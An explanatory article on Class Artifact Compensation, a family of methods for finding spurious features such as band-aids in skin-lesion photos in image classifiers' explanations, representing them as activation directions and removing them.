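# Class Artifact Compensation: removing spurious concepts from trained models

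## Shortcuts in trained models and the idea of compensating for them

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for correcting a trained neural network that relies on an irrelevant feature of its training data. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University of Berlin developed it for image classifiers, and later work extended it to heart recordings. The user looks for the irrelevant feature in explanations of the network's decisions, represents it as a direction in the network's activations, and then either removes that direction or trains the network a little further until it stops using the feature.

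A standard example comes from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. It has 25,331 training images, of which 51% show nevi (moles) and 18% melanomas, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022). Some of the photographs also show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that these band-aids occur only in the class "melanocytic nevus", which is benign and the largest class. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that they occur "dominantly" beside benign lesions. A network can therefore gain accuracy on these pictures by treating a band-aid as a sign that the lesion is harmless, but it could then miss a melanoma that has a band-aid next to it.

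An *artifact* is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A *shortcut* is a model's use of an artifact to reach the right answer. Much of the ClArC literature calls this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. A 1907 investigation found that he was reading his examiner's body language.

Shortcuts are common in medical models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, because pneumonia was more frequent at some hospitals than at others, and cancer detectors that picked up laboratory-specific staining. They link these cases to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer whichever predictive feature is easiest to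 fit. Pahde and colleagues also count slight colour or brightness shifts from different scanners as artifacts, although these have no distinct location in the image. They add that an artifact can lie on top of a lesion, so masking it would also hide medical information.

### Why an ordinary test hides the problem

Developers usually judge a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes) by its accuracy on a test set, which is data kept out of training. The ISIC 2019 organisers did not publish the diagnoses for the official test images, so Anders and colleagues held out 10% of the training set instead. Their network, VGG-16, a widely used image model, classified 82.15% of these held-out images correctly. But the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, and band-aids are associated with benign moles in both, so using this shortcut improves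 the test score. Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, the institute's page on the method, gives this as the general reason why reported accuracy severely overestimates how well such models generalise.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much a shortcut can inflate a model's test results. They studied elliptical coloured patches in images from the wider ISIC archive. They describe the patches as colour calibration charts, and these are probably what other authors call band-aids. The patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a VGG-16 on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it called benign, was 0.750 on the full test set. On benign images with a patch it was 0.999,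 and on those without one it was 0.537. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two (0.46 × 0.999 + 0.54 × 0.537 ≈ 0.75), so it doesn't show the difference between them.

The patches explain only part of this gap. When Nauta and colleagues digitally painted skin over them, specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788, still far above 0.537. They suspect that patches tend to appear beside lesions that are more clearly benign.

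The opposite edit, pasting patches into 361 malignant images, had a more worrying result. Sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions that the model caught) fell from 0.886 to 0.191, and the diagnosis flipped for 69.5% of the images. Testing on a random split could not have revealed this, because the archive has no malignant images with patches.

### Layers, activations and relevance

A neural network computes its answer in a sequence of *layers*. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number from the numbers in the layer below, using weights that training has adjusted. The last layer gives an *output score* for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *Latent activations* are the vector of numbers that a chosen inner layer computes for an input. Pahde and colleagues write this as a split of the network $f$ at layer $l$ into a feature extractor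 $a_l$, which turns an input $x$ into $m$ activations, and a classifier head $\tilde f$, which turns those activations into the answer:

$$f(x) = \tilde f(a_l(x)), \qquad a_l(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m.$$

Most of ClArC happens where activations enter the network's head. One can change the activations there or *fine-tune* the network, which means continuing its training from the existing weights instead of starting again from random ones.

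A *relevance map* shows how much each part of an input contributed to one output score, usually as a heatmap over the image. The ClArC papers mostly compute such maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the simplest form of the rule, a neuron $k$ that holds relevance $R_k$ passes it to the neurons $j$ below in proportion to what each of them contributed, that is, its activation $a_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{jk}$:

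$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which Anders and colleagues compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In practice, they use modified rules at different depths, including one that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Because the total is conserved, we can meaningfully ask what share of a "benign" score was assigned to the band-aid and what share to the mole.

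### How an artifact differs from a backdoor

Two kinds of deliberate attack resemble shortcuts and call for different remedies. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered so that the network misclassifies it; the same alteration has little effect on other inputs. A *backdoor* is a trigger pattern, such as a grey pixel in a fixed place, that an attacker adds to training images of many classes while changing their labels to a target class. After training, the network assigns any image with the trigger to the target class.

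Unlike a backdoor, which someone plants, an artifact occurs naturally in the data. The affected images are correctly labelled and nearly always show genuine signs of the class too. Anders and colleagues infer that an artifact therefore influences the model much less than a backdoor does, which makes it harder to detect. Its influence can still be strong, as the effect of the coloured patches on malignant images shows. Whether a feature counts as an artifact can also depend on expert knowledge of the task. The investigator has the advantage that the affected images are still in the training set, whereas the images that carried a backdoor are usually gone by the time anyone looks.

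To test the difference in detectability, the same team made two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Both copies used a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels. For the artifact, they added the patch to 25% of the "airplane" images and left all labels unchanged. For the backdoor, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled them as "airplane". They then trained a simple convolutional network on each copy. Accuracy on unpatched validation images was 49.1% in the artifact case and 46.6% in the backdoor case.

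They then tried to find the patched images with spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018 for catching backdoors. It takes the activations $a(x_i)$ of all samples with a given label, subtracts their mean $\hat a$, finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most, and scores each sample by how far out it lies along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((a(x_i) - \hat a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

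Anders and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the true list of patched images using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patched image ranks above a randomly chosen unpatched one. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor, a perfect ranking, and about 0.5 for the artifact, no better than a random ranking.

Their explanation is based on the rest of the image. A frog relabelled as "airplane" has nothing in common with airplanes except the patch, so the network can only fit the label by giving the patch more weight than all the frog features. These images end up far from the real airplanes, and the direction of greatest variance runs between the two groups. When the patch is on a real airplane, the network can also use the wings and sky, so the patch adds little and the image stays close to other airplanes.

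This is plausible, though the two conditions differ in how much data they change as well as in how they change it. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so relabelling a tenth of all images as "airplane" roughly doubles that class, while the artifact was added to only a quarter of it. One would also expect an AUC near 0.5 if the network had barely learned the patch. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to rely on activations alone, and the team turned instead to explanations of what the network uses.

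### From deleting data to compensating

Deleting every image with a band-aid and training again is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. Anders and colleagues point out that the deleted images also contain things worth learning, a loss that matters most when data are scarce, and that the original training may have been extremely expensive. Deletion would remove almost half of the benign class from the archive images that Nauta and colleagues used. Pahde and colleagues add that retraining requires access to the full training set and becomes impractical when developers check and correct a model repeatedly, since each newly found artifact would require another full run.

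Editing the images instead of deleting them avoids losing data, but it may not be enough. Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier after painting skin over all the patches in the training set. When they then pasted patches into malignant images, sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512. One possible cause they consider is that the retrained model's output on patches was unpredictable because its training data no longer contained any. If so, removing an artifact from the data does not by itself teach a model to ignore it.

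ClArC was a response to these difficulties. The Berlin team circulated a preprint in 2019 under a different title and revised it in December 2020 as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) published the final version under that title in the journal *Information Fusion*. The framework has three steps.

1. Identify the artifact. The team clusters large numbers of relevance maps with a technique called SpRAy, and a person then inspects the unusual clusters and decides which of them show an artifact.
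2. Model the artifact. From samples with and without it, one estimates how its presence changes the input or, more often, the latent activations, where a concept activation vector (CAV) gives its direction.
3. Compensate for the artifact, by changing the network so that movement along this direction has less effect on the output.

Only the third step alters the model, and it depends on the other two. If the direction mixes the band-aid with the look of the mole, the third step will damage both. The four main variants of ClArC differ in how they carry out the third step.

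- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets the activation along the artifact direction to its average clean value whenever the network runs, without retraining.
- Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) applies that projection only to inputs that meet a condition, for example that they seem to contain the artifact.
- Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to training samples of all classes and fine-tunes the model, so that the artifact stops being informative.
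- Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity along the artifact direction.

The original paper introduced A-ClArC and P-ClArC, and the papers on R-ClArC and RR-ClArC appeared at conferences in 2024.

### Measuring a correction

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction works. The artifact helps the model on ordinary test data, so a successful correction should lower the score, and Anders and colleagues note that this drop is hard to distinguish from one caused by merely confusing the network. Researchers therefore use separate test sets. A *clean* test set contains samples without the artifact, and accuracy on it shows whether the correction has damaged the model. A *biased* test set contains samples with the artifact, and it is called *poisoned* if somebody inserted the artifact on purpose, usually into images of every class.

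Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the images of one digit class in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and trained a network on the result. They repeated this for different classes. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on test data with the same pattern of colouring. On a fully poisoned test set, in which every digit had the colour, some lost only a little accuracy, while others fell to around 10%, the score of a model that gives the same answer for every image.

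Poisoned sets also have weaknesses. A pasted patch can cover the lesion, which is why Nauta and colleagues discarded 131 of their 492 malignant test images. Some artifacts, such as a mannequin's head in a fashion photograph, are hard to paste, so Anders and colleagues added the estimated artifact direction to the latent activations instead. This is convenient but partly circular, because P-ClArC removes the same direction that the tester added. Anders and colleagues therefore used relevance maps to check whether the direction represented the artifact.

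Relevance maps also provide a measure that does not depend on accuracy. *Artifact relevance* is the share of a relevance map that falls on the artifact, computed by laying a mask of the artifact over the map. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which builds ClArC into a repeated cycle of finding and correcting artifacts, measures both accuracy on a poisoned test set and the model's remaining attention to the artifact. Artifact relevance works only for artifacts with a definite place in the image, such as a band-aid, and not for a change in overall brightness. Anders and colleagues also cite work in which researchers manipulated a model so that its relevance maps became arbitrary while its predictions stayed the same. A drop in artifact relevance is therefore much better evidence that a correction worked when accuracy on the poisoned set has also risen.

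## Finding the artifact from the model's explanations

A single relevance map shows what a network used in one image, but not whether it uses the same feature in thousands of others. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, too many for a person to check every map. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the clustering technique in ClArC's first step. SpRAy groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map. It assumes that a network with a shortcut uses different features to classify images with the artifact than to classify the rest of the class, and that the maps reflect this difference.

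### Grouping relevance maps

An analyst runs SpRAy on one class at a time, because the groups it finds across several classes might just match the classes. For the moles in ISIC 2019, the steps would be as follows.

1. Compute a relevance map for the "melanocytic nevus" score of every image in that class. Lapuschkin and colleagues then summed the relevance within small patches, which gives a coarser and more robust map.
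2. Measure how similar the maps are and connect each one to its nearest neighbours. A matrix $A$ records the connections, and most of its entries are zero.
3. Compute the *spectral embedding*, a short list of coordinates for each map, from the graph that these connections form.
4. Cluster the maps by their coordinates, using a standard algorithm such as k-means.
5. Plot the maps in two dimensions and look at the images in each cluster, especially in clusters far from the rest.

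The coordinates come from eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total connection strength. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between connected maps, so maps in the same tightly connected group get similar coordinates. If the graph consisted of three unconnected pieces, three eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups usually have some connections between them, so the analyst looks for a gap between the first few small eigenvalues and the larger ones, and uses the number of eigenvalues before the gap as an estimate of the number of clusters.

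In a simple example, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros in MNIST red and ran SpRAy on that class. The maps formed two distinct clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for zeros that it recognised by shape.

Clustering the images themselves, instead of the relevance maps, may miss what the network is doing. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings of a network playing the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball. Clustering the relevance maps separated important phases of play that the researchers had earlier identified by hand. Clustering the raw game frames showed these phases less clearly.

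### Ranking classes by separability

In the original method, the analyst compares the eigenvalues of different classes by eye. This is feasible for a small benchmark but not for ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy with a *separability score* $\tau$, which ranks the classes so that the analyst can start with the most suspicious ones.

The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard method that looks for directions along which clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside them. Suppose that a clustering divides the embedded maps into $K$ clusters $c_k$ with means $\mu_k$, and that $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. The scatter between clusters and the scatter within them are

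$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in c_k} (x - \mu_k)(x - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Fisher's method chooses directions $w$ that make the ratio $w^\top S^{(b)} w \,/\, w^\top S^{(w)} w$ large. In one dimension, take a cluster at 1, 2 and 3 and another at 11, 12 and 13. The scatter between the clusters is 50 and the scatter within them is 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second cluster were at 3, 4 and 5 instead, the ratio would be 0.5.

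After normalisation, this gives a separability $R(C)$ for each clustering $C$. Anders and colleagues average it over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings, for example with different numbers of clusters:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the right number of clusters in advance. A high $\tau$ means that the network classifies some images of the class in a clearly different way from others, but the difference may not come from an artifact.

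### How well the score finds artifacts

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on their coloured MNIST networks, one for each digit class. They connected each relevance map to four neighbours and divided the maps into two clusters. For the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the coloured and white images lay towards opposite ends of the embedding, and $\tau$ was high. All of these networks except the one for 1 classified fewer than 30% of the digits correctly when every test image had the colour, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned it, if at all, and their maps did not separate.

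The score $\tau$ missed the artifact for the digit 8. It was close to zero, although the network had a fairly strong tendency to call coloured digits "8". For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high although the colour misled the network comparatively little. The score detected most of the learned artifacts, but a network with a value near zero could still be relying on the colour.

ImageNet has no list of its artifacts, so the team could not know in advance which classes contained them and had to rely on their own judgement of what belongs to each class. They computed $\tau$ for all 1,000 classes with a VGG-16 network and inspected 103 by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top group, $\tau$ ranked classes with a suspected artifact well above those without one. In the other two groups the ranking was close to random, and the team found artifacts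 only sporadically. Some of these were in the 20 lowest-scoring classes, so a low score does not show that a class is free of artifacts.

The suspicious clusters were often easy to interpret. The "laptop" class had a strikingly high score because many of its images showed the same laptop lid, rendered from the same angle with different patterns printed on it. A cluster in "garbage truck" shared a watermark. In "stole", a garment worn over the shoulders, the network assigned high relevance to the heads of mannequins. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one of which also appeared in other classes.

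These examples came from relevance maps over pixels, which are similar only when the relevant parts lie in similar places, so they suit a watermark in a fixed corner better than an object whose position varies between images. The team therefore repeated the analysis with the relevance of neurons in inner layers. "Laptop" and "mountain bike", whose artifact was a grey border with a watermark, separated best at the input, while "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer, the fourth.

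Leaving out each cluster in turn and recomputing $\tau$ showed which clusters produced a high score. The cluster whose removal lowered $\tau$ most had contributed most. For "swimming trunks", the top two of the 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks and no recognisable artifact. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not identify them. A program that treated the most separable cluster as the artifact would have picked valid images and missed the actual artifact, so a person has to decide which cluster is the artifact.

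### Inspecting individual concepts

*Reveal to Revise* adds a search that starts from the network's neurons. It uses *concept relevance propagation* (CRP), a method by Achtibat and colleagues that modifies the backward pass of LRP to explain one learned concept at a time. The analyst chooses a neuron in an inner layer and sets the relevance of the other neurons in that layer to zero. Only the chosen neuron's relevance then continues back to the pixels, and the resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that neuron.

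To find out what the neuron represents, the analyst collects the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction. These images are a better guide to shortcuts than the ones that activate the neuron most, because a neuron can be highly active without affecting the prediction. CRP then darkens the irrelevant parts of each image. If only band-aids remain visible, the neuron probably represents band-aids. The number of concepts to inspect depends on the size of the network, not the number of images, so the method suits large datasets.

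The networks estimated children's bone age from a collection of 12,611 hand radiographs. Radiologists had placed a lead letter "L" beside some hands to mark the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the relative size of the letter instead of from the bones. CRP revealed that the networks used these letters, but SpRAy produced no corresponding cluster.

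A plausible reason is that the size of the letter varies gradually with age. SpRAy looks for separate groups, and a gradual change may not form any. By contrast, both methods found the band-aids in ISIC 2019, which are either in the picture or not.

Several neurons may represent the same concept, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so Pahde and colleagues grouped neurons as well as images. They recorded the relevance of each neuron across all images of a class and measured the cosine distance between these records, so that neurons with a similar role lay close together. In a ResNet50, a widely used image network, they found groups of neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint in the melanoma class. The network used exactly the same ruler neurons for "benign keratosis", another type of lesion.

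The choice of method also mattered a lot in their experiments. The ruler images were scattered when SpRAy used pixel maps, but they formed a cluster when it used relevance from an inner layer. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the team brightened 10% of the images showing an enlarged heart. SpRAy, applied to a VGG-16, found a clear cluster of brightened images. Inspecting the neurons was much less helpful, because a change in brightness is hard to recognise in a set of example images.

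A very common artifact may not look unusual. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the heart recordings from patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. In SpRAy, the affected recordings formed a coherent group, but the group was not an outlier. The team found the artifact using *prototypical concept-based explanations* (PCX), which fits several typical patterns of neuron relevance to each class. One pattern clearly corresponded to the noise and covered 50% of the test recordings in the class, the same share the team had altered.

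### From a few examples to a set of labels

ClArC needs a label for whether the artifact is present in each image. If an analyst confirms that a SpRAy cluster shows an artifact, they label the cluster's images 1. With CRP, the analyst can give the same label to the top-ranked images of an artifact neuron. This takes much less work than outlining the artifact by hand, but the labels are incomplete because a cluster can leave out images in which the artifact is small, and a neuron's top-ranked images are only its clearest cases.

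The images in a cluster may also share more than one feature. Anders and colleagues found images of "stole" with rounded corners, but they all showed the same person in the same blue stole. Labels based on these images cannot separate the corners from the stole.

Pahde and colleagues deal with incomplete labels by using the first examples to search for more. They train a CAV $h_l$ on these examples and give every image a *bias score*:

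$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h_l^\top a_l(x).$$

A high score means the image's activations point strongly in the artifact direction. The annotator inspects the highest-scoring images among those without an artifact label and corrects any mistakes. The team then retrains the CAV on the corrected labels and repeats the inspection until the labels stop changing. They also describe a version that uses relevance for a particular class instead of activations, because a feature can be an artifact for one class and a valid sign for another.

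To test the score, they used it to rank unseen test images and compared the ranking with known labels. They used existing labels for the artifacts already in the data, and they knew which images contained the artifacts they had inserted. They report the AUC and the *average precision* (AP). To calculate AP, one goes down the ranking and, at each affected image, notes what share of the images so far are affected. AP is the average of these shares, so 1.0 means every affected image ranks above every clean one.

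The table gives the AP for CAVs at the best and worst of eight tested layers in VGG-16 and ResNet50, and for the best single neuron in any of those layers. The timestamps are in HyperKvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract.

| Artifact | Origin | CAV, best layer | CAV, worst layer | Best single neuron |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Band-aid (ISIC 2019) | Already in data | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
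| Ruler (ISIC 2019) | Already in data | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Pacemaker (CheXpert) | Already in data | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Black microscope circle (ISIC 2019) | Inserted | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Timestamp (HyperKvasir) | Inserted | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Brightness (CheXpert) | Inserted | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The best results are very good, although choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores slightly inflates them. CAVs usually outperform single neurons, but one ResNet50 neuron ranked pacemakers better than any CAV did. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the CAV reached an AP of 0.96 for band-aids but only 0.47 for pacemakers.

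AUC alone can be misleading. The worst layer for timestamps had an AUC of 0.98 but an AP of 0.43. When affected images are rare, even a small share of clean images with high scores can fill much of the top of the list, and the annotator has to look through them.

Some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. The team examined images with no ruler or pacemaker label whose bias scores were at the 99th percentile of that group, and found that they did contain the artifact. They found a similar case for skin markings, where the ink was barely visible. The real AP for these artifacts may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. These cases are also the best evidence that the search can improve existing labels. The ranking test doesn't show how few initial examples are enough or how many rounds of inspection an annotator needs.

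### Locating the artifact in the image

The same CAV can show where the artifact is. *Reveal to Revise* starts an LRP backward pass at the chosen layer with the relevance

$$R_l(x) = a_l(x) \circ h_l,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The entries add up to the bias score, so the backward pass divides this score among the pixels. A threshold then turns the resulting heatmap into a mask. Researchers can use the mask to measure artifact relevance, or to cut out a band-aid and paste it into clean test images.

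Pahde and colleagues checked the masks against the known positions of inserted artifacts. They measured the share of relevance inside the correct area and the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where the computed and correct masks overlap divided by the total area they cover. For timestamps, the third block of ResNet50 placed 74% of the relevance in the correct area, with an IoU of 0.65. For the microscope circle, no layer exceeded 55% or an IoU of 0.16. The networks responded mainly to the edge of the circle, whereas the correct mask covered the whole dark area, so the heatmap may be a poor mask even if it describes the network's behaviour accurately.

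A layer that is good for finding affected images can be bad for locating the artifact in them. In VGG-16, the fourth convolutional layer gave the best ranking of images with timestamps, with an AP of 0.85. It was also the worst of the tested layers at locating the timestamps, with only 18% of the relevance in the correct area.

### What still depends on people

Pahde and colleagues call their procedure semi-automated. Experts still have to judge the unusual clusters or neurons, check the images with high bias scores and decide what the network should unlearn. Judging the clusters or neurons can require medical knowledge, because an unusual strategy may be a valid one that the network rarely needs. For example, PCX found a group of moles for which the network relied on red skin, and a programmer cannot tell from the heatmaps whether that is reasonable. Someone must also choose the layer, and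 the results for pacemakers show how damaging a bad choice can be.

The automated search for further images starts only after somebody has recognised the artifact, so it cannot find artifacts that nobody has noticed. Pahde and colleagues report that they detected every artifact they considered with at least one method. However, they had inserted some of these themselves, and others, such as band-aids and rulers, were already well known. A cluster of rulers is easier to recognise when one expects it. The lead letters and the ImageNet watermarks show that the methods can also reveal unexpected artifacts, but there is no complete list of the artifacts in these datasets, so the number the methods missed is unknown.

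## Representing the artifact as a direction

After labelling the affected images, an analyst estimates the artifact's concept activation vector (CAV), the direction along which most variants of ClArC correct the network. If this direction is wrong, the correction leaves part of the artifact in place and also changes something else.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to test whether a network responds to a concept that people understand, such as stripes. In their definition, as Anders and colleagues restate it, one collects some samples that show the concept and some that do not, records their activations $a$ at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart:

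$$g(a) = v^\top a + b.$$

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and classifies the concept as present if the total is above zero. The CAV is the weight vector $v$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Most researchers train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. Others use logistic, ridge or lasso regression. "Classifier CAV" is a convenient name for a CAV produced by any of these methods.

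The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) contrasts the linear approach with clustering, where the vector for a concept is the centre of a cluster of activations and a sample shows the concept if it lies close to that centre. ClArC requires a direction along which to move the activations, whereas a cluster centre is a position.

Kim and colleagues used the CAV to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a concept. The dot product of the CAV and the output's gradient with respect to the activations gives the change in the output when the activations move slightly along the CAV. Their score, TCAV, is the share of samples with the concept for which this product is positive, so a score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent influence.

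### When the best separator points the wrong way

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to tell two groups apart, which is different from finding the direction in which the activations move when the artifact appears.

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons. The first responds to the artifact $s$ and also to an unrelated feature $d$, such as the colour of the skin. The second responds only to $d$:

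$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Let $s$ be 1 in images with the artifact and 0 in the others, while $d$ varies a lot. The first neuron alone doesn't reliably indicate the artifact, because either $s$ or $d$ can make its activation high. Subtracting the second neuron's activation leaves only the artifact, $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the best classifier has the weights $(1, -1)$. But adding the artifact to an image raises $x_1$ by 1 and doesn't change $x_2$, so it moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Between the classifier's weights and the artifact's direction, it is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, an angle of 45 degrees.

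The second neuron has a weight only because it helps to cancel $d$. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals *distractors*, and they take the argument from neuroimaging, where researchers had run into the same problem when interpreting classifier weights. They also prove a more general version. Let the distractor have variance 1 along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$, and let each neuron have additional independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Among the weight vectors $(1, w_2)$, which all respond equally to the artifact, the one with the least variable output has

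$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and no noise, $w_2$ is $-1$, as in the example. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is $-1/3$, and the cosine with the true direction rises to 0.95. The error is therefore largest when the distractor is strong compared with the noise. Pahde and colleagues show that logistic regression, and an SVM with enough samples, will on average favor the less variable weights over the true direction.

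Differences in scale cause another error. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 also multiplies the artifact's effect on that neuron by 10. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights divides the neuron's weight by 10, because the smaller weight now has the same effect. If the true direction and the classifier CAV were both $(1, 1)$, the true direction becomes $(10, 1)$ and the CAV becomes $(0.1, 1)$. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.20. Rescaling the activations before training the classifier would prevent this, but researchers usually don't do so when they compute CAVs.

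These errors can reverse the result of a sensitivity test. Suppose the rest of the two-neuron network adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its gradient is $(1, 1)$. The artifact raises the output by 1, but the dot product of the gradient with the classifier CAV $(1, -1)$ is zero, so the network would appear not to use the artifact.

### The signal-CAV

The remedy is to turn the regression around. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, one predicts each activation from the label and collects the slopes. The resulting vector is the signal-CAV, which *Navigating Neural Space* calls a pattern-CAV. Up to its length, it is

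$$h = \sum_{x,t} \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t - \bar t\big),$$

where $t$ is 1 for samples with the artifact and 0 for the others, and $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are the means. Each entry is proportional to the covariance between one neuron and the label.

In the two-neuron example, $t$ equals $s$, so the first entry of the signal-CAV is proportional to $\mathrm{var}(s) + \mathrm{cov}(d, s)$ and the second to $\mathrm{cov}(d, s)$. If $s$ and $d$ are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the signal-CAV points along $(1, 0)$, the true direction.

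With two possible labels, the formula reduces to the mean activation of the samples with the artifact minus the mean of those without it. For example, two images without the artifact, with $d = 0$ and $d = 2$, have activations $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$. Two images with the artifact and the same values of $d$ have activations $(1,0)$ and $(3,2)$. The means are $(1,1)$ without the artifact and $(2,1)$ with it, so the difference is $(1,0)$. The distractor cancels out because it is equally common in both groups.

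Independent noise drops out in the same way when there are enough samples, and rescaling a neuron rescales its entry in the signal-CAV by the same factor. The signal-CAV also has no penalty strength to tune. Anders and colleagues already used a difference of means in a small illustration of ClArC with logistic regression, but they switched to an SVM for neural networks, so their results with directions in activation space come from classifier CAVs.

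If $d$ is on average higher by $\delta$ in images with the artifact, the signal-CAV becomes $(1 + \delta, \delta)$, which no longer points in the true direction. For $\delta = 1$, its cosine with the true direction is 0.89, still better than the classifier's 0.71. For $\delta = -1$, the signal-CAV is $(0, -1)$, at right angles to the true direction. The classifier's weights are still $(1, -1)$ in both cases. The signal-CAV is therefore the better choice when other features are independent of the artifact, but it is not guaranteed to be when they are correlated with it.

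### Measuring the alignment

To find the true direction in a real network, researchers add the artifact to an image and record how its activations change. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, did this with three artifacts. They brightened hand radiographs in the Bone Age dataset, added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs, and hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in ISIC 2019, a change that is hardly visible. If $\Delta a(x)$ is the change in activations for image $x$ and $\overline{\Delta a}$ is its average over all images, the *overall alignment* of a CAV $h$ is the cosine similarity

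$$\bar s = \frac{h \cdot \overline{\Delta a}}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\overline{\Delta a}\rVert}.$$

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the signal-CAV reached an overall alignment of more than 90%. CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression stayed below 60%, even with tuned penalty strengths. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, two other image networks, gave similar results.

All the CAVs aligned less closely with the change in individual images, although the signal-CAV often scored twice as high as the others. Some images hardly changed when the team added the artifact, for example when a black timestamp landed on a dark background. A single direction describes an artifact's average effect better than its effect on a particular image.

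Dreyer and colleagues used each CAV to produce a heatmap locating the artifact in the image. For all three inserted artifacts, the different types of CAV highlighted much the same areas, so the heatmaps did not reveal the misalignment. A sensible heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a CAV points in the right direction.

*Navigating Neural Space* extends the comparison to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The team inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightened 20% of the radiographs in one of five age groups in Bone Age. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, they designed ten classes, each defined by one body part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part. The signal-CAV aligned better with the true direction than the SVM's CAV in every layer and on every dataset,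 but the SVM was better at separating samples with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand improved the classifier CAVs, but they still did not match the signal-CAV.

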